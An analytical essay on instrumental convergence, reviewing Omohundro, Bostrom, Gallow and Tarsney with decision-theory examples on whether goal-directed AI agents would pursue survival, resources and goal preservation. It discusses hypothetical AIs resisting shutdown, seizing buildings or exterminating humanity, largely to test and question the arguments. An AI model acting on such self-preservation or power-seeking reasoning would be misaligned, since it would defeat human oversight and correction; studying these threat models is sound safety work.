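# When agents with different goals choose the same means, and when they do not

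## What it means for means to converge or diverge

An agent's final goal is whatever it wants for its own sake, and a means is anything it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. A doctor trying to cure malaria and a teenager trying to win a chess title can both use money, health and spare time, and an observer could guess this without knowing either goal. Sometimes agents with different final goals pick different means, which is called instrumental divergence. An observer who does not know an agent's goal can then predict little about its choice.

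The idea of convergent means is older than the debate about AI that made it famous. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), finds it in Kant's argument that beings of limited powers all have reason to want a world where people help one another. It also appears in John Rawls's "primary goods", the things a reasonable person would want whatever else they wanted. Those arguments were hopeful because they implied that nearly everyone has a reason to cooperate. In writing about AI, the same reasoning is a cause for worry, because the means include staying switched on and gathering resources that people also need.

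### The thesis and its two ranges

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the AI version of the argument in a March 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Omohundro's example was a robot that cares only about playing chess. It will act to stay on, because it can't play chess once someone switches it off. It will also want space, time, energy and matter, since more of these helps with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) summarizes the reasoning: if the goal is to play good chess, and better algorithms would improve play, it makes sense to try to improve the algorithms. Omohundro admitted exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but called them "perverse" and thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

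The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His five candidates were survival, keeping the same final goal, better reasoning, better technology and resources. The first two allow an agent to continue pursuing its present goal and keep it motivated to do so. Better reasoning improves its decisions, better technology gets more out of the same inputs, and resources help with nearly any project.

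An example from Bostrom shows why the second half of the quoted phrase matters, though he uses it to object to Omohundro's word "drives". Nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, yet filing is a fairly convergent means in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with almost any other goal. This convergence depends on there being a tax office, so the same people with the same ambitions would not file returns on an island without one.

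The paper describes more cases in which an agent's circumstances stop it from choosing the usual means. An agent with reliable expert advice available may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has found a suitable rock and cemented itself there. An agent that needs partners to trust it may do well to change its final goals where they can see it, although agents generally guard their goals. An agent that arrives after its rivals have secured everything within reach has nothing left to acquire. Bostrom concedes that nobody fully understands how the presence of other powerful agents would alter the list.

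The claim is about both goals and situations, where a situation is the acts open to an agent, what each may lead to, and the choices that follow. The obvious test, averaging over both, requires a way to assign probabilities to each. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow sees a natural way to do this for possible goals but not for possible decisions, so he fixes the decision first and varies the goal within it. That seems to be the only workable order. However, a result about one kind of decision applies only to that kind, and somebody has to argue separately that the agents people worry about will face it.

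### Useful to have, rational to pursue

The thesis also contains an inference from "most agents would be helped by having this" to "most agents will pursue this". Gallow distinguishes these two claims, and only the second predicts what agents will do.

Whether it makes sense for an agent to pursue something useful depends on what trying requires, the odds of success, what happens if the attempt fails, and what else the agent could be doing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible might benefit from having advanced technology, but stopping to develop it would only delay the milk.

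Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same split, under the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. If one rolls all of an agent's goals into a single overall ranking of outcomes, this becomes another entry under costs and Gallow's point already covers it. It does show how little follows from the bare fact that something serves *one* of an agent's goals. (Thorstad's main target is a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.)

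The word "incentive" is ambiguous. When someone says that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire computing power, they may mean that the power would be useful to it or that pursuing it would be its best move. Gallow complains that people defend the first claim and then conclude the second.

One reply is that a superintelligent agent could get resources and technology at so little cost that the gap closes. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs has assumed something about the agent's desires. I think the reply is still partly right, because tasks do take less time and energy as ability rises. But ability does not determine how much an agent minds losing an hour, and a machine that wants above all to keep calculating digits of pi might mind a great deal.

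Whether a means is useful also depends on what it is compared with. Sharadin argues that an act promotes a goal only relative to some other act. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources helps with almost any goal if the alternative is acquiring none, but not if the alternative is acquiring moderate amounts. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now will do as well with one dollar as with a million. Bostrom had also considered modest goals, and thought that an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could always use extra resources to check its count once more, as long as acquiring them had no relevant drawback. The two cases are compatible because the paperclip maker has endless time and can acquire resources without drawback, while the gum buyer is already at the shop and wants the gum now.

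### An agent whose goal nobody knows

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what an AI will pursue. We can use its goal if its designers succeeded in giving it a known one, or human motives if it is a copy of a human mind and inherited them. Otherwise, we can look at the means that many different goals share. To see how much this third method can predict, we first need a rule for how an agent with a known goal chooses.

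The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. A number stands for how much the agent wants each possible outcome. An act gives each outcome some probability, and such a spread of probabilities is called a lottery. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes W, of the probability of W given A times the value of W:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

Suppose a traveller cares only about where she ends up, and values the coast at 10, the lake at 6 and the hills at 0. A bus goes to the lake. A coach goes to either the coast or the hills, depending on a coin toss. The bus is worth 6 to her and the coach is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so she takes the bus. If she instead valued the coast at 10, the hills at 6 and the lake at 0, the coach would be worth 8 and the bus 0, so she would take the coach. The second goal is a permutation of the first, which means it rearranges the same values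 among the outcomes.

Omohundro thought capable agents must obey the rule, though not everyone agrees. He argued that agents who break it are open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep moving from city to city, wasting time and energy. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney doubts such arguments but adopts the rule as the standard account of what it is to be good at choosing means. The rule places no limit on what the agent wants.

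An observer may not know an agent's values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, the observer can infer nothing about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is, and so has no reason to think it is pursuing one outcome rather than another. This can be expressed mathematically by drawing the agent's values at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. A random agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose values are drawn in this way.

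The step is questionable because a thesis about which combinations are possible does not imply that they are equally likely. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument, but notes that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things.

"No favourites" also has more than one meaning. Gallow requires that every outcome have the same average value, that values be as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that the value of one outcome carry no information about the value of another. Tarsney requires that any assignment of values be exactly as likely as each of its permutations, that the distribution rule out no assignment, and that complete indifference have probability zero. He does not require values to be independent or symmetric around an average.

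The traveller example shows how Tarsney's conditions differ from Gallow's. The lake bus beats the mystery coach in four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 6 and 0, but in only two of the six ways to assign 10, 4 and 0. Tarsney's conditions allow either kind of list to be more common, so they don't determine which vehicle a random traveller is more likely to board. Gallow's conditions give each list the same weight as its mirror image, which makes the traveller equally likely to board either vehicle.

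### How much convergence is enough

Gallow counts an act on a menu of *n* acts as convergent if a random agent has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it. With four acts on the menu, a 26 per cent chance is enough, even though 74 per cent of random agents would choose something else. A means can therefore be convergent in this sense while the agents mostly diverge. Gallow compares this to people picking a number between one and a billion, who are very unlikely to pick 500,000,000, though they are more likely to pick it than 456,034.

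Tarsney defines three grades of convergence for choices between two acts, and each grade must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the favoured act as the other. This includes even odds, as between a bus to the lake and a bus to the coast, so weak convergence alone may not help predict the choice. Convergence is strict if the favoured act is more likely, and absolute if a random agent chooses it with probability 1. For example, if the traveller can have either a raffle ticket with equal chances of all three places or a free pick among them, she takes the free pick whatever her values, unless she is indifferent between all three.

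These grades measure how widely agents agree on a means, but they do not make it possible to predict in detail how agents will pursue it. Bostrom warned that a very intelligent agent might pursue a convergent means in ways nobody had thought of. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* adds that skill makes strategies more similar, since two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way. That seems true, but the engines share a goal, so the example is evidence about the effect of competence and only weak evidence about agents with different goals.

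### What the situation contributes

If a shuttle to the railway station replaces the mystery coach, the traveller can take a train from there to the coast or the hills. Taking the lake bus is a goal-specific act, which suits a traveller who wants the lake but rules out the other two places. Taking the shuttle is an option-preserving act, because she can still choose between the coast and the hills at the station. She prefers the shuttle whenever the lake is not her favourite, which has a probability of two-thirds if her preferences are drawn at random in any way that treats the three places alike. This is strict convergence, even though a third of random travellers still take the bus.

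The coach and the shuttle lead to the same two places. The only difference is that the traveller, rather than a coin, now decides between them, and that later choice is enough to shift the odds for every distribution Tarsney allows.

The two-in-three figure depends on a symmetry: for every traveller who loves the lake and dislikes the coast, there is an equally likely one with those two values swapped. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose work Tarsney names as the closest precedent for his own, used permutations of this kind to prove a theorem about power-seeking. If every vehicle takes only cash, travellers bound for all three places will first queue at the same cash machine, because their different goals all require money. Trade-offs can instead make their means diverge. The station has no train to the lake, and if the rail fare is steep, someone who likes the coast only slightly better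 may settle for the bus. Competition can also change which means is best. If a crowd is heading for the last seats on the coast train, those seats could be gone by the time a traveller reaches the platform, so she might do better to take the bus or to get to the station before the crowd.

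## A single choice between acts: why random goals rarely favour one

Without the station, the connecting trains and the crowd, the traveller makes only one choice, so no act can put her in a better position for a later one. Gallow begins with this case, the simplest in which to look for instrumental convergence. He allows any menu of acts, any consequences and any probabilities, and works out how a random agent would choose. With two acts, the agent is always equally likely to choose either. With three or more, random agents lean somewhat towards acts whose results they can predict.

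### Outcomes that record the act

Some of these results depend on how much detail an outcome contains. Suppose a bus and a taxi both go to the lake. If outcomes are just places, both vehicles lead to the same outcome and the traveller has no reason to prefer either. If an outcome is a full history of the trip, "the lake by bus" and "the lake by taxi" are different outcomes, and she may care which one she gets. Gallow calls a decision small-world if some outcome could follow from more than one act, and grand-world if each outcome could follow from only one.

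He borrows the words from Leonard Savage, the inventor of Bayesian decision theory, and admits to abusing them slightly. Binmore (2017) recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a small world. But a decision can be grand in Gallow's sense and still be very simple, like a choice between three tickets where each outcome includes the ticket. Savage's warning is therefore not a reason to reject the model, but it is a reason for care when the outcomes are whole futures of the real world.

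The distinction matters in a decision Gallow calls Certain and Uncertain Acts. For each outcome, the agent has one act that is sure to bring it about. She also has one uncertain act that might bring about any of them. The traveller, for example, could buy a ticket to the coast, the lake or the hills, or a mystery ticket that goes to one of the three at random. If she cares only about the place, the mystery ticket can never be her single best choice, because its expected utility is an average of the utilities of the three places, which cannot exceed the largest of them. It ties for best only when she likes all three places equally. In the grand-world version, she may enjoy not knowing where she is going, and then the mystery ticket can beat all the others.

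Gallow's first two propositions concern which goals are possible, not how common they are. Proposition 1 is that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour one and infinitely many favour the other. If the acts are A and B, some set of outcomes is more probable under A than under B. A goal that assigns the value *x* to every outcome in that set and a lower value *y* to every other outcome favours A by (*x* − *y*) times the difference in probability. Since *x* can be any number larger than *y*, there are infinitely many such goals, and swapping the acts gives infinitely many that favour B.

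It is easier for an act to be better than one alternative than to be better than all of them, as the mystery ticket showed. Proposition 2 is that in a grand-world decision, infinitely many goals make any given act better than all its alternatives. The agent only has to value every outcome in which she performs the act at *x*, and every other outcome at some lower value *y*. In effect, she wants to do that act for its own sake. This method fails in a small world, where some outcomes don't specify which act she performed.

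A reader asked Gallow whether suicide was the only goal that gives an agent no reason to preserve itself, and he answered that Proposition 2 shows there are infinitely many others. That is correct, but infinitely many goals also favour survival, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about what most agents will do. Gallow describes both propositions as warm-up exercises that do not challenge the thesis.

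He thinks grand-world decisions are the right ones to study because real agents face them. Suppose an agent most wants to calculate digits of pi and could take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. An estimate of how likely it is to do so should allow for the possibility that it would rather not interrupt its calculations. Many formal treatments of convergence, including that of Turner and colleagues, start from small worlds and leave such preferences out. Allowing for them seems right, but the grand-world model, combined with Gallow's assumptions about random goals, also makes a preference for having come by bus as strong, on average, as a preference for the lake over the hills.

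### What a random goal cannot be

Gallow puts three main conditions on the distribution of goals, and each of them excludes something. (He also assumes that values vary continuously, so that exact ties have no probability.)

Every outcome must have the same average value, so agents can have no general tendency to like one outcome more than another. Anyone who expects most AIs to enjoy being switched on, or an AI trained to write code to like writing code, needs a different distribution.

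The requirement that values be symmetric around the average excludes populations in which most goals are lopsided in the same direction. For example, an agent might want exactly one of eleven outcomes and be indifferent between the other ten. It can take an act that is sure to produce the first outcome, or an act that produces one of the remaining ten with equal chances. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the eleven, it takes the uncertain act ten times in eleven, because that act gives it a chance of getting its favourite. An agent that hates one outcome and is indifferent between the rest takes the certain act ten times in eleven instead. Gallow's conditions make the two kinds of agent equally common. The AI in most thought experiments is of the first kind, wanting one peculiar thing and caring about nothing else, so a population of such AIs would not behave like Gallow's random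 agents.

Independence rules out any link between the values of related outcomes, so we can't infer anything from a traveller's love of the lake at noon about what she thinks of it at one o'clock. Tarsney does without this condition because he doesn't think that ignorance of an agent's goals clearly justifies it. When Gallow posted a draft of his paper in 2023, under the title *Instrumental convergence?*, several readers also objected that agents will value similar outcomes alike. Another reader doubted that the models corresponded to reality. Gallow replied that he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis, and that anyone who rejected it should say which distribution would make sense of the claim that an agent's goals are "likely" to favour gathering resources. That demand is fair, but the lopsided goals above show that the choice of distribution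 can change the result.

### Two acts, even odds

Proposition 3 is the central result for one-off decisions. For any two acts A and B, a random agent is equally likely to prefer A or B.

The proof is short. Start by measuring each value as a distance above or below the common average. This lowers both expected utilities by the same amount, so it changes no preference. A's advantage over B is then

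Z = Σ (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) × D(W)

where the bracket is how much more probable A makes the outcome W than B does. When Z is positive the agent prefers A, and when Z is negative it prefers B. Now take the mirror image of the agent's goal, in which an outcome that was 5 above the average is 5 below it, and so on for all the others. The probabilities stay as they were and every value changes sign, so Z changes sign too. Symmetry and independence together guarantee that a goal and its mirror image are equally likely. Every goal that favours A by some margin therefore has an equally likely partner that favours B by the same margin. The distribution of Z is symmetric about zero, and the two preferences have the same probability.

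The traveller who valued the coast at 10, the lake at 6 and the hills at 0 took the lake bus over the coach. If the average value is 5, her mirror image values the coast at 0, the lake at 4 and the hills at 10. The coach is worth 5 to both travellers, but the bus is worth only 4 to the second, so she takes the coach.

Gallow points out that the result holds in small worlds as well as grand ones. It also holds under weaker conditions than his, because the proof requires goals and their mirror images to be equally likely but does not require values to be independent. One critic of the draft suggested drawing goals from a Gaussian process, a distribution that can give similar outcomes similar values. If all outcomes have the same average value, it also makes mirror images equally likely, so the odds between two acts remain even.

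The proof also doesn't depend on what the acts are. A might be to build a factory and B to leave the site empty, and random agents would still split evenly between them. The factory has no use here because the agent never makes another decision. It is only a feature of a history that the agent happens to like or dislike. A commenter on the draft objected that this made the one-off model irrelevant, since instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later. Gallow replied that he had started with the easy cases to present the main ideas.

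The complaint is right that the result rules out little. Two-thirds of random travellers took the shuttle that let them choose between the coast and the hills on arrival, and that one later choice was enough to produce the preference.

Proposition 3 also implies that if the acts in a one-off decision differ in their expected consequences, at most half of all random agents will choose any given act, however many acts are available. An agent that picks A out of a hundred acts must prefer A to B, one of the other acts, and only half of random agents do.

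### Three or more acts

Even if each act in every pair is equally likely to be preferred, some acts on a longer menu can be chosen more often than others. The mystery ticket is an extreme case. Under Gallow's conditions, half of random travellers prefer it to the lake ticket, half prefer it to the coast ticket, and half prefer it to the hills ticket, but in a small world no traveller prefers it to all three.

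An act gets chosen by coming first, and some acts come first more often because their expected utility varies more from one random agent to the next. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that all values come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of independent values, with the probabilities as weights. Its variance is therefore the variance of a single value multiplied by the sum of the squared probabilities. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is proportional to the square root of that sum:

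‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

This number is lower the more an act leaves to chance. It is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, about 0.91 for an act with a 90 per cent chance of one outcome and a 10 per cent chance of another, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes, and about 0.32 for an act with ten equally likely outcomes. A random agent may feel strongly about any one outcome, but when an act could lead to ten unrelated outcomes, the good and bad ones mostly cancel, so the agent seldom rates the act very high or very low.

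A worked example gives the size of the effect. An agent has three acts, which share no outcomes. One has a certain outcome, one has two equally likely outcomes and one has ten. If the variance of a single value is 1, the expected utilities of the acts have variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. For the agent to choose the certain act, that act must have a positive lead over both of its rivals. Each lead is a difference between two normal variables, so it is also normal, and its average is zero. The two leads are correlated because the certain act's own expected utility is part of both. Their correlation is the certain act's variance divided by the square root of the product of the variances of the two leads:

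r = 1 / √(1.5 × 1.1) ≈ 0.78

The probability that two such variables are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), a formula that Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces to Stieltjes in 1889. Here it gives 39 per cent. The same calculation for the other acts completes the table. An act comes last as often as it comes first, because every goal has an equally likely mirror image that ranks the acts in reverse.

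| Act | Variance | Correlation of its two leads | Comes first | Comes second | Comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1 | 0.78 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.5 | 0.53 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Ten equally likely outcomes | 0.1 | 0.12 | 27% | 46% | 27% |

The gaps are modest, considering how different the acts are. In Gallow's own example, the three acts have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

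Proposition 4 is the general version. If values come from the same normal distribution, then in any grand-world decision a random agent becomes more likely to choose an act as that act leaves less to chance, with the rest of the menu held fixed. Gallow's proof has a small gap. A wider spread raises an act's chance of beating each rival when the agent likes the act more than average, and lowers it when the agent likes the act less than average, but Gallow argues that it raises the chance in both cases. The conclusion still holds, because an act the agent likes less than average would rarely have beaten every rival anyway, so the loss in those cases is small. With a single rival the gain and the loss are equal, so spread makes no difference to a choice between two acts.

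The proposition depends on the world being grand. Suppose the traveller cares only about places, and the values she assigns them are independent and normally distributed. One bus goes to the lake, and a second does too, except for a 1 in 100 chance that it ends up in the hills. A coach goes to the coast or the hills, depending on a coin toss. The coach leaves by far the most to chance, yet about 50 per cent of random travellers take it, against 42 per cent for the first bus and 8 per cent for the second. This happens because the buses are nearly the same option, so they split the travellers who prefer the lake. In a grand world this can't happen under Gallow's conditions, because an agent's opinion of one act gives no information about its opinion of another.

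By Proposition 5, a random agent facing a grand-world decision with *n* acts chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1). To be chosen, the act must be preferred to each of the *n* − 1 others, and it has an even chance in each comparison. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of its being preferred in all of them would be exactly 1/2^(*n*−1). But an act preferred to one alternative is probably one the agent likes, which makes it more likely to be preferred to the next, so the true probability is at least that high.

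With three acts, an act's minimum share of random agents is 25 per cent, and the act with ten outcomes gets 27. If it had a thousand outcomes, its share would fall to about 25.02 per cent, because every random agent would find it almost exactly average and pick it only when both alternatives were worse than average, which happens a quarter of the time. If an act had one certain outcome and its two rivals had a thousand outcomes each, about 49 per cent of random agents would pick it, just short of the limit of one half.

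These limits are not very reassuring. If an AI can carry on working, ask for help or seize the building, at least a quarter of random agents will seize the building. Instrumental divergence makes a harmful act hard to predict and just as hard to rule out. The guaranteed minimum falls quickly as the number of acts grows, to 12.5 per cent with four acts and about 0.2 per cent with ten, so it depends heavily on how one divides an agent's possible behaviour into acts.

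### What leaves less to chance

The lean towards predictable acts would support the usual list of convergent means if gathering resources, developing technology or staying alive made the future easier for the agent to predict. Gallow sees no reason to think they generally do, and some reason to think the opposite. An agent that improves its own mind can't easily foresee what it will choose afterwards. The results of new technology are hard to predict. And if the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may make history less predictable.

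Proposition 4 gives resources no general advantage, because it concerns how predictable the whole outcome is, whether or not the agent succeeds. A spare battery makes it more certain that a machine will finish its job, but a machine that is sure to fail is just as predictable as one that is sure to succeed. The battery may also open up many possible futures that a dead machine would not have. Resources therefore narrow the range of likely outcomes in some situations and widen it in others.

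One reader of the draft argued that a world with fewer agents is easier to predict, so the bias must favour getting rid of them. Gallow replied that even if the aftermath were predictable, the attempt would depend at every stage on how people responded, which could make it one of the less predictable acts available. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that many agents already behave quite predictably. The first reader agreed, but still thought that fewer agents would make the world easier to predict. Gallow's theorem can't settle this, because it takes the agent's probabilities as given and the disagreement is about what those probabilities would be. His more modest claim, that getting from this bias to human extinction requires further argument, still stands.

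### Likelier than the alternatives, but not likely

Even when the bias favours an act, the act may still be improbable. Gallow's comparison with people who favour round numbers when picking a number between one and a billion applies to any long list of options. Suppose there are a hundred acts that share no outcomes, where one has a certain outcome and each of the other ninety-nine has two equally likely outcomes. Under the same normal distribution, about 4.5 per cent of random agents choose the certain act, and just under 1 per cent choose any particular one of the others. The certain act is chosen more than four times as often as any other, but more than 95 per cent of agents choose something else.

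Gallow makes the same point about catastrophe. Even if the bias made a superintelligent agent somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to gardening or to dancing the Macarena, extermination might still be unlikely. A 4.5 per cent chance of disaster would be alarming, but it would not justify calling disaster the default outcome. In a one-off decision, no single act can have better than even odds.

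Random agents can still favour a tool that many acts share. If ninety of a hundred equally predictable acts use the same tool, nine in ten random agents will use it, although no single act is likely. A critic of the draft applied this to plans with several steps, arguing that random agents may be evenly split between any two complete plans even though nearly all the plans that come out best begin by improving the agent's technology.

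## Choices that leave more choices

Most agents may take the same first step even when most of them don't follow the same complete plan. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one outcome and the right branch leads to a junction with a choice of three others. If the values of the four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent goes left only if its favourite is on the left, so 75 per cent of random agents go right.

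This example has the same structure as the shuttle to the railway station, with one more train. The advantage again disappears if chance, rather than the agent, makes the later choice. The three outcomes must also differ in ways the agent cares about, since having three versions of the same outcome is hardly better than having one.

### What the extra choices are worth

Thorstad points out that even if many agents are likely to pursue power, we still don't know how much of it they will pursue. We can similarly ask how much a random agent would give up to have further choices. The fork gives a rough answer if we make the right branch worse by some amount and see how many agents still take it.

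Suppose the values are normally distributed and going right costs every agent the same amount, *c*, measured in standard deviations of value. If the left outcome is worth *x*, the agent goes left when all three outcomes on the right are worth less than *x* + *c*. The share of agents who go right is therefore

P(right) = 1 − ∫ φ(x) Φ(x + c)³ dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x + c) is the probability that a single value falls below *x* + *c*. For a different number of outcomes on the right, that number replaces the 3.

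| Cost of going right | One outcome on the right | Three outcomes | Ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| Half a standard deviation | 36% | 61% | 81% |
| One standard deviation | 24% | 45% | 68% |
| Two standard deviations | 8% | 18% | 34% |

A random agent's values for two outcomes differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, so a toll of one standard deviation is large but not extraordinary. It is enough to make most agents go left when there are only three outcomes on the right. Agents split evenly at a toll of about 0.84 with three outcomes on the right and about 2.5 with a hundred, so having about thirty times as many outcomes only triples the toll that splits them evenly.

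A toll that everyone dislikes departs from Gallow's conditions, but he does give reasons why having more options might have drawbacks. A longer menu takes longer to think about, and an agent can rationally prefer a curated list. An agent with more options than its neighbours may also face resentment and competition. The table doesn't show how large these drawbacks are in any real situation, and 75 per cent is the right figure only if they are negligible.

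### Take or Wait

Gallow's own example is a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Suppose that there are five prizes and that an agent still waiting on the last day has to take the last one. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, a random agent has an 80 per cent chance of waiting on the first day.

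Gallow gives two explanations for this bias, because philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another act would later have higher expected utility. A sophisticated agent doesn't trust herself to follow a plan. She works out what she would choose at the last stage, uses that to work out what she would choose at the stage before, and continues back to the present.

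He illustrates the difference with a game in which sophisticated and resolute agents behave differently. An agent who wants only paperclips will have a chance to hand over one paperclip tomorrow. A perfect predictor has already given her 100 paperclips if she will hand it over, and none if she won't. Today she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Suppose she judges each act by how glad she would be to learn that she had done it. If she hears the prediction, she will see no point in giving up a paperclip tomorrow, so she will keep it and will have received nothing. If she doesn't hear it, she will hand the paperclip over, because doing so would be evidence that she had received the 100. A sophisticated agent foresees this, gives up 90 to avoid hearing the prediction, and ends up with 9 paperclips. A resolute agent keeps the 90, hears the prediction, hands over the one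 paperclip anyway because that was her plan, and ends up with 99.

In Take or Wait, the resolute agent has five plans, one for each prize. Each plan is certain to get its prize, so each is equally likely to be the best, and four of the five begin with waiting. The sophisticated agent compares today's prize with the one she expects to take if she waits, which is the best of the other four. Today's prize has an even chance of beating any given one of those four, but only a one in five chance of beating them all.

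The bias is equally strong for both kinds of agent in this game, and in any ordinary series of choices where nobody is predicting the agent and her goal stays fixed, though Gallow warns that it may not always be. In such cases, the later steps of the best initial plan are still the best choices when she reaches them, so sticking to the plan and reasoning backwards lead to the same acts. Even in other cases, an agent who can bind herself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

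The agreement among random agents doesn't last. A quarter of those who waited on the first day take the second prize, a third of those still waiting take the third, and half of the rest take the fourth. By the end, each prize has gone to a fifth of the agents. An observer could have predicted that most agents would wait on the first day, but not which prize any of them wanted.

### Plans that share a first step

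A reader of Gallow's draft objected that nearly all evenly matched plans might begin with better technology. In the reader's example, an agent can either make a million small edits to the world or spend its first move improving its technology and then make 999,999 edits, each ten times as large. The reader suggested applying Gallow's 1 in *n* test to first moves instead of complete plans.

Gallow had already accepted this reasoning. In Take or Wait, any two plans are equally likely to be preferred, but four out of five random agents make the same first move. The bias towards acts that allow more choices is one of only three kinds of convergence he finds. In the reader's example, though, he thought two biases pulled in opposite directions. More plans might begin with better technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be larger.

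The reader then revised the example to remove both effects. The agent now knows exactly what each act will do, and improving its technology leaves it with the same number of acts to choose from, changing only how much each later edit can do.

Gallow's results don't support convergence in that version. If outcomes record every move and their values are independent, each first move begins the same number of histories, so agents are no more likely to improve the technology than to make any other first move. The reader's conclusion holds only if agents care mainly about the final state of the world and many of them want a state that small edits can't reach in time. That may well describe the agents people worry about better, and the reader admitted that the answer depends somewhat on how goals are distributed. Gallow's sequential results therefore support the objection when a first step adds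 later choices, but when it only makes later acts more powerful, the objection also needs a defense of some assumption about what agents want.

### Russian roulette

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards acts that allow more choices need not be a bias towards staying alive, because those acts may not guarantee more choices. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a 1 in 6 chance of being killed. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Random agents lean towards playing because it may lead to more choices.

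A version with at most two rounds is small enough to work out. It has five outcomes. The agent can stop at once (S₁), die in the first round (D₁), survive and stop (S₂), die in the second round (D₂), or survive both rounds (A). She plays the first round if

(1/6) D₁ + (5/6) × max(S₂, (1/6) D₂ + (5/6) A) > S₁

where each letter stands for the value of that outcome to her. Suppose the five values are independent and come from the same normal distribution. She stops at once if S₁ is worth more than both of the plans that begin with playing. Its leads over those two plans have a correlation of about 0.63, so the formula that gave the odds for three acts applies here too. It gives 1/4 + arcsin(0.63)/(2π), or about 36 per cent. The other 64 per cent of random agents play.

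About 33 per cent of random agents plan to play once and then stop, and about 31 per cent plan to play twice. Around 15 per cent of all random agents die. If the game had only one round, agents would choose between two acts with nothing to follow, and half would play. Adding a second choice raises the share who play to 64 per cent, and adding a third raises it to about 70.

In the two-round version, a resolute agent who picks the plan with the highest expected utility plays 64 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a sophisticated one. Gallow says that a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, because he assumes that a resolute agent is equally likely to choose any of the plans, which would make her play two times in three. But the plans that involve playing leave more to chance, so they have the highest expected utility slightly less often than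 he assumes.

These agents are so reckless because, on average, they don't mind dying. Gallow defines an agent's desires over whole histories of the world, including those in which she dies early or never existed. Under his conditions, agents on average desire those histories no less than any others. He sees no reason to rule such desires out, since he points out that people can want never to have been born.

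The result also depends on the safe option ending the game, whereas staying alive usually leaves an agent with more to decide. Suppose she can pick among three outcomes if she takes the safe option, and among three others if she plays and survives, with no further rounds. Then roughly 55 per cent of random agents take the safe option. If playing meant certain death, the choice would be the fork from the start of this section, with death as the left branch, and 75 per cent would stay alive. Random agents therefore do tend to choose survival when death removes their later choices, but this bias weakens as the risk of death falls, and a few extra choices on the dangerous side can reverse it.

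Gallow makes a similar point about human extinction. People might threaten an agent's survival, so a future without them might leave the agent more choices. But people also force decisions on an agent by making offers, objecting and changing their minds, so an agent alone in the universe might have little to decide. Counting choices doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Keeping the same goal

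Gallow finds keeping the same final goal the most plausible of Bostrom's five convergent means. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the standard argument, which is that an agent fixated on maximising some quantity will never choose an act that it foresees would make it stop maximising that quantity.

Changing its own goal can sometimes serve an agent well. One of Gallow's examples is an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button reverses the change. The agent can't do what it wants without changing its goal, and changing back and forth lets it keep returning to the left button.

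Still, he finds that random agents favour keeping their desires in many simple cases. Suppose an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If all she cares about is which of the two she gets, keeping her desires can't leave her worse off. Half of random agents prefer *a* and will get it either way, while the other half prefer *b* and will get it only if they keep their desires.

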